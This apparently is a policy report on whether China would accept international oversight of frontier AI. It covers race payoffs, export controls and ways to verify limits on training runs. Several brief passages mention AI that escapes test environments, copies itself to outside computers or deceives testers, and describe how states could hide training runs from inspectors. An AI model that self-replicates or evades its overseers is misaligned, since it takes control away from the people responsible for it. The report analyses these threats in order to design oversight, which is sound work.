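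In the CFC-11 case, scientists could also collect evidence without Beijing's permission because the gas crossed borders. Foreign testers can study open-weight models with similar independence, but not closed or unreleased ones. If China stops foreigners from downloading its best models, outside testers will depend more on the access Beijing grants.

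## Would limits on AI serve China's interests?

A government has little reason to admit inspectors unless it wants the limits they would enforce. China could gain from limits that covered a few dangerous AI abilities and bound the US equally. A general freeze would suit China much less, because it would keep its developers behind their US competitors. Even Chinese leaders who feared a catastrophe could sensibly refuse to slow AI development if they expected the US to continue.

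### A two-player example

Suppose the US and China each choose whether to restrain their AI development or to race. The table gives China's payoff for each combination of choices, and the US payoffs are the same with the roles reversed. The numbers are illustrative, and higher numbers mean better results.

| | US restrains | US races |
|---|---|---|
| **China restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **China races** | 5 | 2 |

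If the US holds back, China gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 4 by holding back too. If the US races, China gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for China whatever the US does. The same is true for the US, so both race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose China's leaders come to fear that the winner of a race might lose control of its own AI, so the payoff from racing alone drops from 5 to 3. Their best choice then depends on p, the chance that the US holds back.

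- Restraint pays 4 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p on average.
- Racing pays 3 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + p on average.

Restraint is better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, which requires p to be above two thirds. If China's leaders put p at 50 percent, the expected payoff is 2 for restraint and 2.5 for racing, so they race despite their fear. If they put p at 80 percent, the expected payoff is 3.2 for restraint and 2.8 for racing.

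Concern on one side only doesn't prevent a race. If the US still values racing alone at 5, it will race whatever China does. China's leaders can work this out, so they put p, the probability that the US holds back, at zero. Restraint is then worth 0 to China and racing is worth 2, so both countries race, just as they would if neither were afraid. If both are afraid but neither knows that the other is, both may still race, which is why a way to check the other side's behaviour matters so much.

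American officials already reason this way. On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). A Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States.

The example leaves out a lot. Real governments can hold back a little, watch what happens and respond, which makes cooperation easier than if they had to choose only once. But this works only if each side discovers cheating before the cheater gains a decisive lead.

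### Wide use or superhuman machines?

How much China would lose by limiting AI depends on what it wants from the technology. Official policy mostly focuses on getting AI widely used. The government's AI Plus policy aims to spread AI across 90 percent of the economy, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Singer, in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, calls this a "grand AI experiment" and thinks China might be the first country to face the resulting upheaval in the labour market. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an older plan, from 2017, aimed for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030, but a country can lead in AI without building a machine that surpasses humans.

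Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, much larger than is usual today, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Graylin and colleagues report that the state now owns part of DeepSeek, which is pursuing AGI. But their contacts in Chinese laboratories mostly used "AGI" to mean AI that can do human work, which is closer to the aims of AI Plus than to a race for superintelligence.

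Beijing therefore seems to want wide use first, while keeping the more ambitious option open. If so, some limits would hurt China much more than others. A cap on the largest training runs would do little harm to a factory or hospital that needs a cheap, reliable model, since such models already exist. A ban on releasing open-weight models would hurt more, because China would lose some of the influence it has when others build on its models. Roughly 70 percent of the derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

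### How a freeze looks from behind

McGuire puts China about eight months behind the US, which matches the gap CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones.

The gap in computing power is wider. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power this year as US firms will. The UN panel's estimate that China has about 15 percent of the power in the largest AI supercomputers is compatible with this, because McGuire counts only new domestic production and many of China's supercomputers presumably use foreign chips. Graylin's contacts described Huawei's AI chips as roughly two generations behind the best and said that Chinese developers still train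 their leading models mostly on Nvidia's Blackwell-class hardware, which they access through partners abroad.

Other supposed Chinese advantages seem less important. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but Qian argues that power can't make up for a lack of chips. She notes that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and that Chinese laboratories pay salaries roughly an eighth as high as American ones.

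A freeze would preserve all of the trailing side's disadvantages. In the example, we could represent them by lowering China's payoff for mutual restraint from 4 to 2.5. Its payoff for racing alone is still only 3, because its leaders are still afraid. But China now gets 3 rather than 2.5 by racing if the US holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the US races, so racing is once again better whatever the US does. A country that is behind can therefore take the danger seriously and still reject a freeze.

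China's history makes the prospect of permanent second place worse. openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* connects Chinese attitudes to AI with the "Century of Humiliation", the period from the Opium Wars to 1949 when foreign powers dominated a technologically weaker China. According to the article, the US commerce secretary's talk of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology recalled the Opium Wars.

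Unlike a freeze, a ceiling would let China catch up with the US. If both countries agreed not to build models above a certain level of ability, the US would reach that level first and have to stop, while China could continue until it reached the same level. This could suit China better than the present race, but it would suit the US less, and Americans who worry about China would probably call it a trap.

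### The calls to slow down

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't say how. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that that summer's calls for a slowdown received some coverage in mainstream Chinese media but prompted no official statement.

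In an essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei wrote that democracies could slow AI development only by as much as their lead over "authoritarian regimes" allowed, and that they should keep this lead as large as possible. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted Washington to limit chip sales and crack down on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. The US would thus hold back a little while making sure that China couldn't race. Amodei acknowledged that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation, but his requests gave Beijing little reason to offer it.

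Two days later, the Foreign Ministry complained of "fearmongering". Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. CNA reports that China Daily compared the plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia as saying that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by US firms.

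These reactions were directed more at the essay than at the idea of slowing down. Sheehan and Zhuang observe that when a proposal comes with an attack on the Communist Party, the Party will always answer the attack. China Daily's editorial also argued that the two countries "should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. This suggests that the newspaper did not want to rule out all shared limits.

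About two weeks before the essay, state television published two conditions for talks. The first was that the two sides distinguish "a genuine security threat" from ordinary technological competition. The second was that the US first show that any rules would bind its own companies, including through outside audits. The post also raised the possibility of joint testing, and possibly regulation, of abilities that could do serious harm. The Center for American Progress thinks the US had mostly met the second condition. That seems generous, because the compulsory audits it cites are required by an Illinois law and don't start until 2028. But the conditions describe the kind of deal that the earlier example supports, in which both sides hold back and each can see that the other is doing so. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, similarly argues that Beijing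 wants an equal seat where countries set AI standards.

Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism more often than rejection in the wider Chinese technology and policy community. Some people doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. Some influential people in Chinese AI policy privately told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in slowing down as one response. This is the best evidence of Chinese support for a slowdown, but it is weak because these people are unnamed and haven't said the same in public. Tsinghua CISS claims that a consensus on the need to address AGI's risks is emerging in China. It cites recent public remarks by Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai about safety evaluation and responsible deployment, but both men could support careful testing without wanting anyone to slow down.

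The US government was no more receptive. Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy", and wrote before his September meeting with Xi that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", adding that China agreed. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Channing Lee (2026) notes the apparent paradox of an American president siding with Beijing against restraint. Their agreement seems unsurprising, because two governments that each expect the other to race will both reject a pause.

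### What US chip controls do to trust and bargaining

In January 2026 the US Commerce Department allowed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip that it had previously banned, under rules that the Council on Foreign Relations called "strategically incoherent". The department tightened access again on 16 November.

Chinese companies couldn't import the best chips but could legally rent them in other countries, a gap the November rule closes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it will give Chinese companies more than the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand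 or Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies.

The effect could be large. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (cited in Singh 2026, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia row*). A former OpenAI researcher quoted in the same article says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. If he is right, the rule threatens the next generation of the models discussed in this report.

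McGuire thinks controls like these are the best way to get a safety agreement. He argues that closing every loophole could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. Chinese leaders would then see American AI as a profound threat and would want an agreement that restrained it, even modestly. China would have little leverage in the talks and would fear being caught cheating.

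The plan is coherent, and the example partly supports it, since China loses less by giving up a race it can't win. But the plan also requires the US to accept limits after getting so far ahead, and a longer lead would give it less reason to. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and none had a clear answer. If they would always want a larger lead, China could fall two years behind and still receive no offer.

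The controls also make Chinese officials less likely to believe that the US would keep a bargain. Graylin's contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that Washington would honour an agreement. They most often asked for Chinese firms to be removed from US sanctions and export-control lists. The agency that issued the November rule said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. The Treasury, Bessent's department, also leads the AI dialogue with Beijing, so it was asking China to cooperate on safety while helping to cut its access to chips. The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

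This may have been deliberate. According to *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), Trump often threatens or punishes China over technology before such meetings, and a restriction he can lift gives him something to trade. The January decision shows that he is willing to lift one. But a policy that changes twice in a year is hard to rely on, so Chinese negotiators might not grant anything permanent in return, such as access to their laboratories.

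### China's own export controls

China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. According to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), the US had blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models on 12 June, and by early July Chinese officials were discussing restrictions with Chinese companies.

The draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. It would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that the public could comment until 15 November. On 20 November the draft wasn't yet law, but companies already had to register exports of anything on the list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no such requirement in earlier revisions, and suggests that officials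 want the data before they decide what to license.

Some of the AI items look like a list of dangerous capabilities. According to Colville's summary in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would ban exports of AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, escaping test environments and copying itself. Frontier models would need a licence if they have at least 2 trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, or rank in the top ten on a recognised leaderboard. The Commerce Ministry said the aim was to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control".

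Safety doesn't easily explain other parts of the draft. It would ban exports of some systems that detect deepfakes, even though they protect people, and would require licences for some software that translates languages spoken in China. It covers only exports, so a company could still build a self-copying model and use it in China. It also exempts foreigners who use a Chinese model online, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This makes some sense for safety, since a developer can monitor online users and cut them off, but it also protects the companies' foreign revenue. ChinaTalk says that in recent years Beijing has used this list mainly for technologies that give it leverage over other countries, such as rare-earth processing.

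Technology already in the public domain is exempt, and open-source exports may qualify for "automatic licensing". Colville asks whether the licensing will be little more than paperwork or a new way to control open-source AI. That will depend on how officials use it. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports the ministry's position that the revision is routine and not aimed at any country, but the timing makes that difficult to believe.

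The draft seems mainly a measure of economic and strategic control, though it also addresses some real dangers. It is still the clearest sign that Beijing is willing to put legal thresholds on advanced AI. To apply them, officials would need to know how much computing a company had used and whether its model could escape a test environment, and an inspector would need the same information. The draft also weakens China's complaints about American controls, because Beijing would be using the same kind of controls itself.

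### The case that China would race regardless

McGuire makes the fullest argument that Beijing would refuse any serious limit. He says China's leaders worry more about falling further behind the US than about what terrorists might do with AI. They believe they can close the gap, so they won't accept anything that stops them from trying. They would also see a limit on AI as a form of arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have partly blamed the Soviet Union's decline on its concessions.

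McGuire also argues that China has never had an experience like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Washington and Moscow made no substantive progress on nuclear arms before that crisis, but within nine months they had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. He says that at the 2024 talks in Geneva, the US sent technical experts while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He led US policy on AI and China at the White House under Biden, so he probably knows what happened in Geneva, but he is also defending a policy he worked on.

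The argument explains why no Chinese official has publicly supported a slowdown. It explains less well why China accepted chemical weapons inspectors under rules that apply to everyone. Much of the evidence for it, such as Beijing's rejection of Amodei's plan, is equally consistent with China being willing to limit its AI development on equal terms.

### Why Party leaders might fear uncontrollable AI

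The Center for American Progress argues that limits would serve China's interests because a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten the Party's rule. This argument holds even if Beijing doesn't care about humanity or trust Washington, so it is more persuasive than an appeal to shared values.

But the Center also thinks the Party probably sees American laboratories as the greatest danger and believes it has its own under control. That fear would not lead China to restrain itself. In the example, it lowers China's payoffs only when the US races, perhaps from 2 to 1 if China races too and from 0 to −1 if China holds back. Racing still gives China a higher payoff whether the US holds back (5 against 4) or races (1 against −1). China would therefore have a strong interest in slowing OpenAI and Anthropic but no new reason to slow DeepSeek. It might still accept shared limits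 in order to get limits on the Americans, if it could check that they were complying.

The fear would change China's own behaviour only if it extended to Chinese models. TC260's latest framework and the disclosures by DeepSeek and other Chinese developers about misbehaving agents suggest that technical staff and regulators have begun to worry about those models too. Trivium's Kendra Schaefer thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. She also thinks a major security incident could change how Beijing treats open-weight releases, but she expects Beijing to withhold information about what happened, based on its behaviour during Covid-19. An incident might therefore make China more cautious but no more cooperative.

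The threat of mass unemployment gives Party leaders another reason to be cautious about AI. Sheehan reports in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fear of it has risen sharply over two years and seems to have reached senior officials, who also worry about the public's anxiety itself. These concerns could lead them to slow the use of AI in some industries, but would give them little reason to limit a laboratory's largest training run, and even less to let foreigners inspect it.

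### Which observations would help to decide

Under either argument, Beijing would attend the AI dialogue, warn about loss of control and criticise American chip policy, so none of these actions would help to decide between them.

China's treatment of its own laboratories would be more informative. If regulators delayed a Chinese model at home because it could escape its test environment, or if the planned standard on agents required tests for deception, Party leaders would have shown that they fear Chinese AI as well as American AI. The final version of the export controls could also help reveal China's motives. If officials keep the thresholds for dangerous abilities and apply similar ones inside China, safety was probably a motive. If they drop those thresholds but keep the controls on chip designs and solar technology, McGuire's view becomes more likely.

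A serious incident in China would test both views. McGuire's comparison with the Cuban Missile Crisis implies that a bad enough shock could change Beijing's priorities. If a Chinese AI agent shut down a hospital network and developers carried on as before, it would be hard to argue that the Party's interest in survival leads to restraint.

Washington could learn the most about China's willingness to accept limits by proposing that both countries hold back models that pass an agreed danger threshold, with equal checks on each side and no demands about chips. A refusal would make the case that China would race regardless much stronger. If China accepted, it would have to let the Americans check what its laboratories were doing.

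## Which oversight powers would China be likely to accept?

The day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told reporters that "super intelligence" might be "too super" and that the two leaders would "do some joint guardrails". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. "Guardrails" could mean a shared list of dangers or foreign inspections of data centres, and China would probably accept a list much more readily than inspections.

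### Seven powers, from the mildest to the most intrusive

The answers below are rough judgements about the next five years or so. They assume that the US would accept the same terms, although it currently would not accept several of these oversight powers.

| Power of the body | Would China accept it? | Confidence | US position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scientific assessment | Yes, it already takes part | High | Voted against the UN panel |
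| Standards and training | Yes, if it helps to write the standards | High | Prefers partners it has chosen |
| Incident notification | Yes with the US, probably with a wider body | Medium | Proposed the channel with China |
| Exchange of test methods | Probably | Medium | In favour, between the two governments |
| Joint testing of models | Perhaps for released models, probably not for unreleased ones | Low | No public offer to China |
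| Inspection of data centres | Probably not soon | Low | Rejects control by international bodies |
| Binding limits | No to a general cap on training, perhaps to a ban on a few dangerous abilities | Medium on the cap, low on the ban | Opposes anything that would "stifle" AI |

China voted for the UN's scientific panel and took part in both editions of the International AI Safety Report. Its experts also organise their own assessments. In March 2026 more than 50 specialists discussed a planned report on the risks of frontier AI and how countries could govern them together, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). The main reason for doubt is that Chinese developers publish little for such a panel to assess.

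WAICO offers standards and training. Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Foreign Ministry invited more countries to join it. The best contrary evidence is that China didn't sign the Seoul ministers' statement, which called for work on thresholds for severe risk. China seems comfortable with standards it helps to write, but less comfortable with a threshold that other governments could use to declare a Chinese model dangerous.

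Beijing has already agreed to an incident channel with Washington. A wider system would need a common definition of an incident and a reporting deadline. The GCSP article suggests a deadline of about 72 hours and lists examples of incidents, including the theft of a model's weights, a harmful autonomous cyberattack and a significant loss of control. China might well agree to this, since it already requires companies to report serious incidents at home. But its conduct over Covid-19 suggests that it would promptly report incidents that foreigners could see anyway, and report others late or incompletely.

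China's Action Plan proposes safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, which is strong evidence that it would exchange test methods. The obstacle is partly bureaucratic. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, meaning that the people who know how to test models aren't the ones who make decisions. It expects one or two years of work to produce several modest technical and political channels, not a single arms-control treaty. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that each delegation pair senior officials with engineers.

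China and the United States may find it easier to start with biology than with cyberattacks, because each suspects the other of hacking but neither wants terrorists to have a pathogen. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* sees a small but real chance of an early agreement on model safeguards or on screening synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences. The Center for American Progress proposes that both countries also publish their research on aligning and controlling AI. China would give up little by doing so, since it could share a method without revealing a model.

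The best evidence that China might accept joint testing is the August post from state television that raised "joint testing and possible regulation" of dangerous abilities. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) traces the post to a social media account affiliated with the broadcaster, so it was probably an authorised hint, but it was not an offer from a ministry. The easiest form of joint testing would have both governments run the same test on an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 and compare results, because nobody would have to reveal secrets. Testing an unreleased model from DeepSeek or OpenAI would be much harder, and the Center for American Progress expects that Washington would want to consult its allies first.

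The strongest evidence that China would accept inspections of data centres is its long record of admitting chemical inspectors to commercial plants. But Beijing refused audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and none of its statements on AI governance offers foreigners access to a laboratory or data centre. Confidence is low mainly because nobody has asked China to accept such inspections under a proposal that the US also supported.

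Beijing would probably refuse a binding general cap on AI training, because it could preserve the American lead. A binding ban on a few abilities, such as an AI copying itself, would disadvantage China much less, and China's draft export controls already name that ability.

China might accept a limit such as a ban on self-copying AI before it accepted inspectors. Such a ban would be easy to sign if, like the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, it included no means of checking compliance, but it would then give an oversight body nothing to do.

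### Proposals that ask for more

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most advanced AI. The agency could inspect systems above some threshold of ability or computing power, require audits of them and restrict their use. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the next month that he favoured a similar idea. In July 2026 some of Graylin's contacts in Shanghai proposed a related standard for safety evaluation, but they did not necessarily want inspectors. No Chinese official seems to have publicly endorsed an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. The closest official text is Xi's 2023 Initiative, which supports only discussions about an institution within the UN.

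An international agency can start with limited powers. The IAEA opened in 1957, but the treaty that made its inspections compulsory for most countries took effect only in 1970. An AI body that began with training and shared tests could suit China, although it might never gain stronger powers.

MIRI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has drafted an agreement under which the US and China would lead a coalition to cap the size of AI training runs, ban some dangerous research, track AI chips and check how their owners use them. This would demand more of both countries than anything they have discussed. No Chinese official appears to have supported the agreement, and the Trump administration does not support it either.

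The Strategic Foresight Group's proposed global compact, which the GCSP article describes, would require extra scrutiny of models trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations and with abilities well beyond those of earlier models, but developers could still build them. The compact would cover only four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. Beijing would probably find a threshold for scrutiny easier to accept than a cap on training runs, because the threshold would leave Chinese companies free to catch up.

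An expert committee of the World Internet Conference has proposed emergency procedures. It released its plan at Wuzhen on 8 November 2025, according to China Daily (2025). Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. As Concordia AI summarises the plan, it would operate mainly through the UN and has three parts:

1. Countries would agree on which uncontrollable risks could threaten human survival, and would jointly restrict the use of AI in sensitive work on missiles and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
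2. They would share evaluation tools and testing platforms, so that one country could warn others of a dangerous model.
3. If someone identified a catastrophic risk, emergency procedures would begin. These could include suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of a model.

If a laboratory in Hangzhou found an agent copying itself to outside computers, the plan would require China to alert other countries, testers to look for the same behaviour in similar models, and laboratories to stop the relevant experiments. Concordia AI's summary does not specify who would declare the emergency or what would happen if a government refused to act. A suspension would also need to be legally binding within each country. In China, Zhou Hui's proposed "safety valve" would let the State Council impose one, but that is still a scholar's suggestion.

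The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* goes further on enforcement than Chinese diplomats usually do. It suggests drawing ideas for credible AI compliance from the IAEA, which combines "rigorous inspections" with technical help, and ideas for "transparent, impartial, and enforceable dispute resolution mechanisms" from the World Trade Organization. Its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, MiniMax, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT.

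This is the closest thing to an official Chinese plan for emergency powers over AI, because the country's main AI regulator runs the conference. But the contributors supplied material or comments, so being named doesn't commit their employers to every recommendation. No senior official appears to have endorsed the suspension procedure. Still, Chinese experts proposed such a power under a government-run organisation's name, which they would be unlikely to do if the leadership had already ruled it out.

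### How to check a limit on training

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes checking for large training runs. A treaty would ideally ban dangerous AI directly, but the paper argues that this isn't yet workable because people understand the dangers too poorly. Inspectors can calculate the size of a run, though it is an imperfect sign of danger.

Take a limit of 10²⁶ operations, the figure in China's draft export controls. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as an Nvidia H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40 percent of that rate.

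- With 100,000 chips, the data centre performs 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. It reaches 10²⁶ in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.
- With 10,000 chips, it performs 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and needs 25 million seconds, or about 290 days.

If inspectors came every 90 days, the larger data centre could start and finish a forbidden run between visits, but a run at the smaller one would span at least three visits. Large sites would therefore need continuous monitoring, while occasional visits might be enough for small ones.

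*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes verification in two steps. Inspectors would first exclude computers that couldn't support a large training run, such as personal laptops, so most owners would be unaffected. They would then check that the remaining computers weren't being used for large training runs.

For that second step, an inspector would have to count the chips, see how they were connected and learn what they had been used for. Counting is the easiest of these tasks. The same chips can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, so a company could describe a training run as ordinary business. To catch this, an inspector would need records of the computing work or instruments that measured it. More detailed records would make cheating harder, but they would also reveal more of the company's methods.

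A government could also keep a whole data centre secret. Chips draw about 700 watts each, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. A data centre that size would be hard to hide from satellites or an electricity company. One with 10,000 chips draws 7 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary factory. A government could also split a training run across many small sites. A site with 750 H100s, roughly the threshold in the US export rule of November 2026, would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, but about 130 such sites working together efficiently could do it in a month.

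*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls for several overlapping methods and acknowledges that training spread over many sites is a growing problem for inspections. It suggests checking a building's design during construction, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants, to make sure it has no hidden rooms. Cameras could show whether anyone had removed chips or tampered with the monitoring equipment. Suppliers' records could reveal an undeclared data centre, because data centres need many specialised parts besides chips.

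Other methods would work even if a developer split its training among small sites. Inspectors could track each chip from manufacturer to owner, or rely on employees to report cheating. Whistleblowers would be a weak safeguard in China, where an engineer who told foreigners about a secret data centre could be prosecuted for revealing state secrets. A draft AI law by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would punish companies that retaliate against whistleblowers, according to ChinaFile, but it hasn't been enacted.

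Monitoring devices inside chips would avoid some of these problems, but the two governments probably wouldn't trust them. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026, it required the chips to pass through the US for testing, and Fudan University reports that this increased Chinese fears of tampering and back doors. Tsinghua CISS adds that Anthropic's Claude was accused in a Chinese vulnerability database of containing a back door, after which Alibaba banned it internally. American officials would presumably be just as suspicious of a monitor made by Huawei. The two countries could build the device together and let each side take apart random samples, but that would be slow.

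Even with perfect monitoring, the limit would eventually become outdated. If developers learned to get the same ability from half as much computing, a run that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take 5 × 10²⁵ and become legal. The treaty would need a procedure for lowering the limit, and China and the US would have to trust whoever operated it.

### Five objections and possible answers

Chinese officials usually state their terms in general language. On 28 September the Foreign Ministry said relations with the US should rest on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). Their objections to a particular inspection plan would probably be more specific.

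Beijing would not want foreigners to decide when to enter a Chinese data centre, because it would see this as a breach of sovereignty. Two arrangements might still persuade China to join. Chinese inspectors could do the work under agreed rules while foreigners watch, though this depends on the honesty of the government being checked. Alternatively, unannounced visits could require consensus, which would let that government block them.

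The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a better design. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, and the inspected country may cover sensitive equipment unrelated to the suspicion. China joined on those terms, so it has accepted at least once that it can't veto an inspection. But the procedure long went unused, and a government with something to hide could still delay the inspectors at the gate.

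**Military secrecy.** An AI agreement could leave out military sites, as both governments would probably demand. But then either country could move a forbidden training run to an army data centre. Tracking chips from the factory would limit this, because a large diversion would show up as a gap between the number of chips manufacturers had sold and the number civilian inspectors had found. The armed forces would have to disclose roughly how many chips they held, though not where. China doesn't disclose the size of its nuclear arsenal, so it may refuse even that.

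The oversight body could give China equal standing by applying the same rules to American laboratories. But the US government would dislike an equal ceiling on training runs, because it would let China catch up.

China would also want to know that the US would stay in any agreement. A treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the US Senate, which rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and a less formal agreement might not survive the next president. Starting with measures that either side can stop, such as exchanging methods for testing AI, would reduce the damage if the other side left, but it would not commit either side to continue.

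There is a small sign that Beijing's insistence on equality leaves some room for talks with countries that have larger nuclear arsenals. China has objected to three-way nuclear negotiations, but KJZZ reports that Trump, Xi and Putin met together for the first time in November 2026 and agreed to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. That agreement is far from arms control.

**Chip controls.** MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the AI talks, which seems possible for modest exchanges. Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the New York talks in September did not cover American restrictions on advanced chips. Beijing still agreed to the dialogue.

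Keeping the subjects apart would be much harder once inspectors started counting chips. Washington would learn from a complete register of Chinese data centres which companies had smuggled or rented chips it had tried to deny them, so those companies would have good reason not to declare the chips. The agreement could forbid governments from using inspection data to enforce export controls, or grant an amnesty for chips companies already owned. But American officials would find it hard to ignore what they had learned, and Congress might see an amnesty as a reward for smuggling. Alternatively, the US could relax export controls in exchange for inspection access. That would give China a real benefit, but the US could lose the access after selling the chips.

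China has repeatedly promised developing countries a voice, and in November its Foreign Ministry called AI a common asset of humanity (UA.News, *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development*). An oversight body could give these countries seats on its board and offer training and computing power to members that obey the rules. The IAEA, which combines inspection with technical help, is a useful precedent because most countries would have little for an AI inspector to see and would need another reason to join.

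A large membership could also make the body slow and political. Countries that depend on Chinese models might not vote to inspect a Chinese laboratory, and American allies might similarly protect OpenAI. The US and China could agree on the checks first and then open the agreement to others, which would probably produce stronger rules. But countries such as Kenya or Indonesia would then join a body whose main rules two richer countries had already settled, and China has spent years telling developing countries that they should have more say in such decisions.
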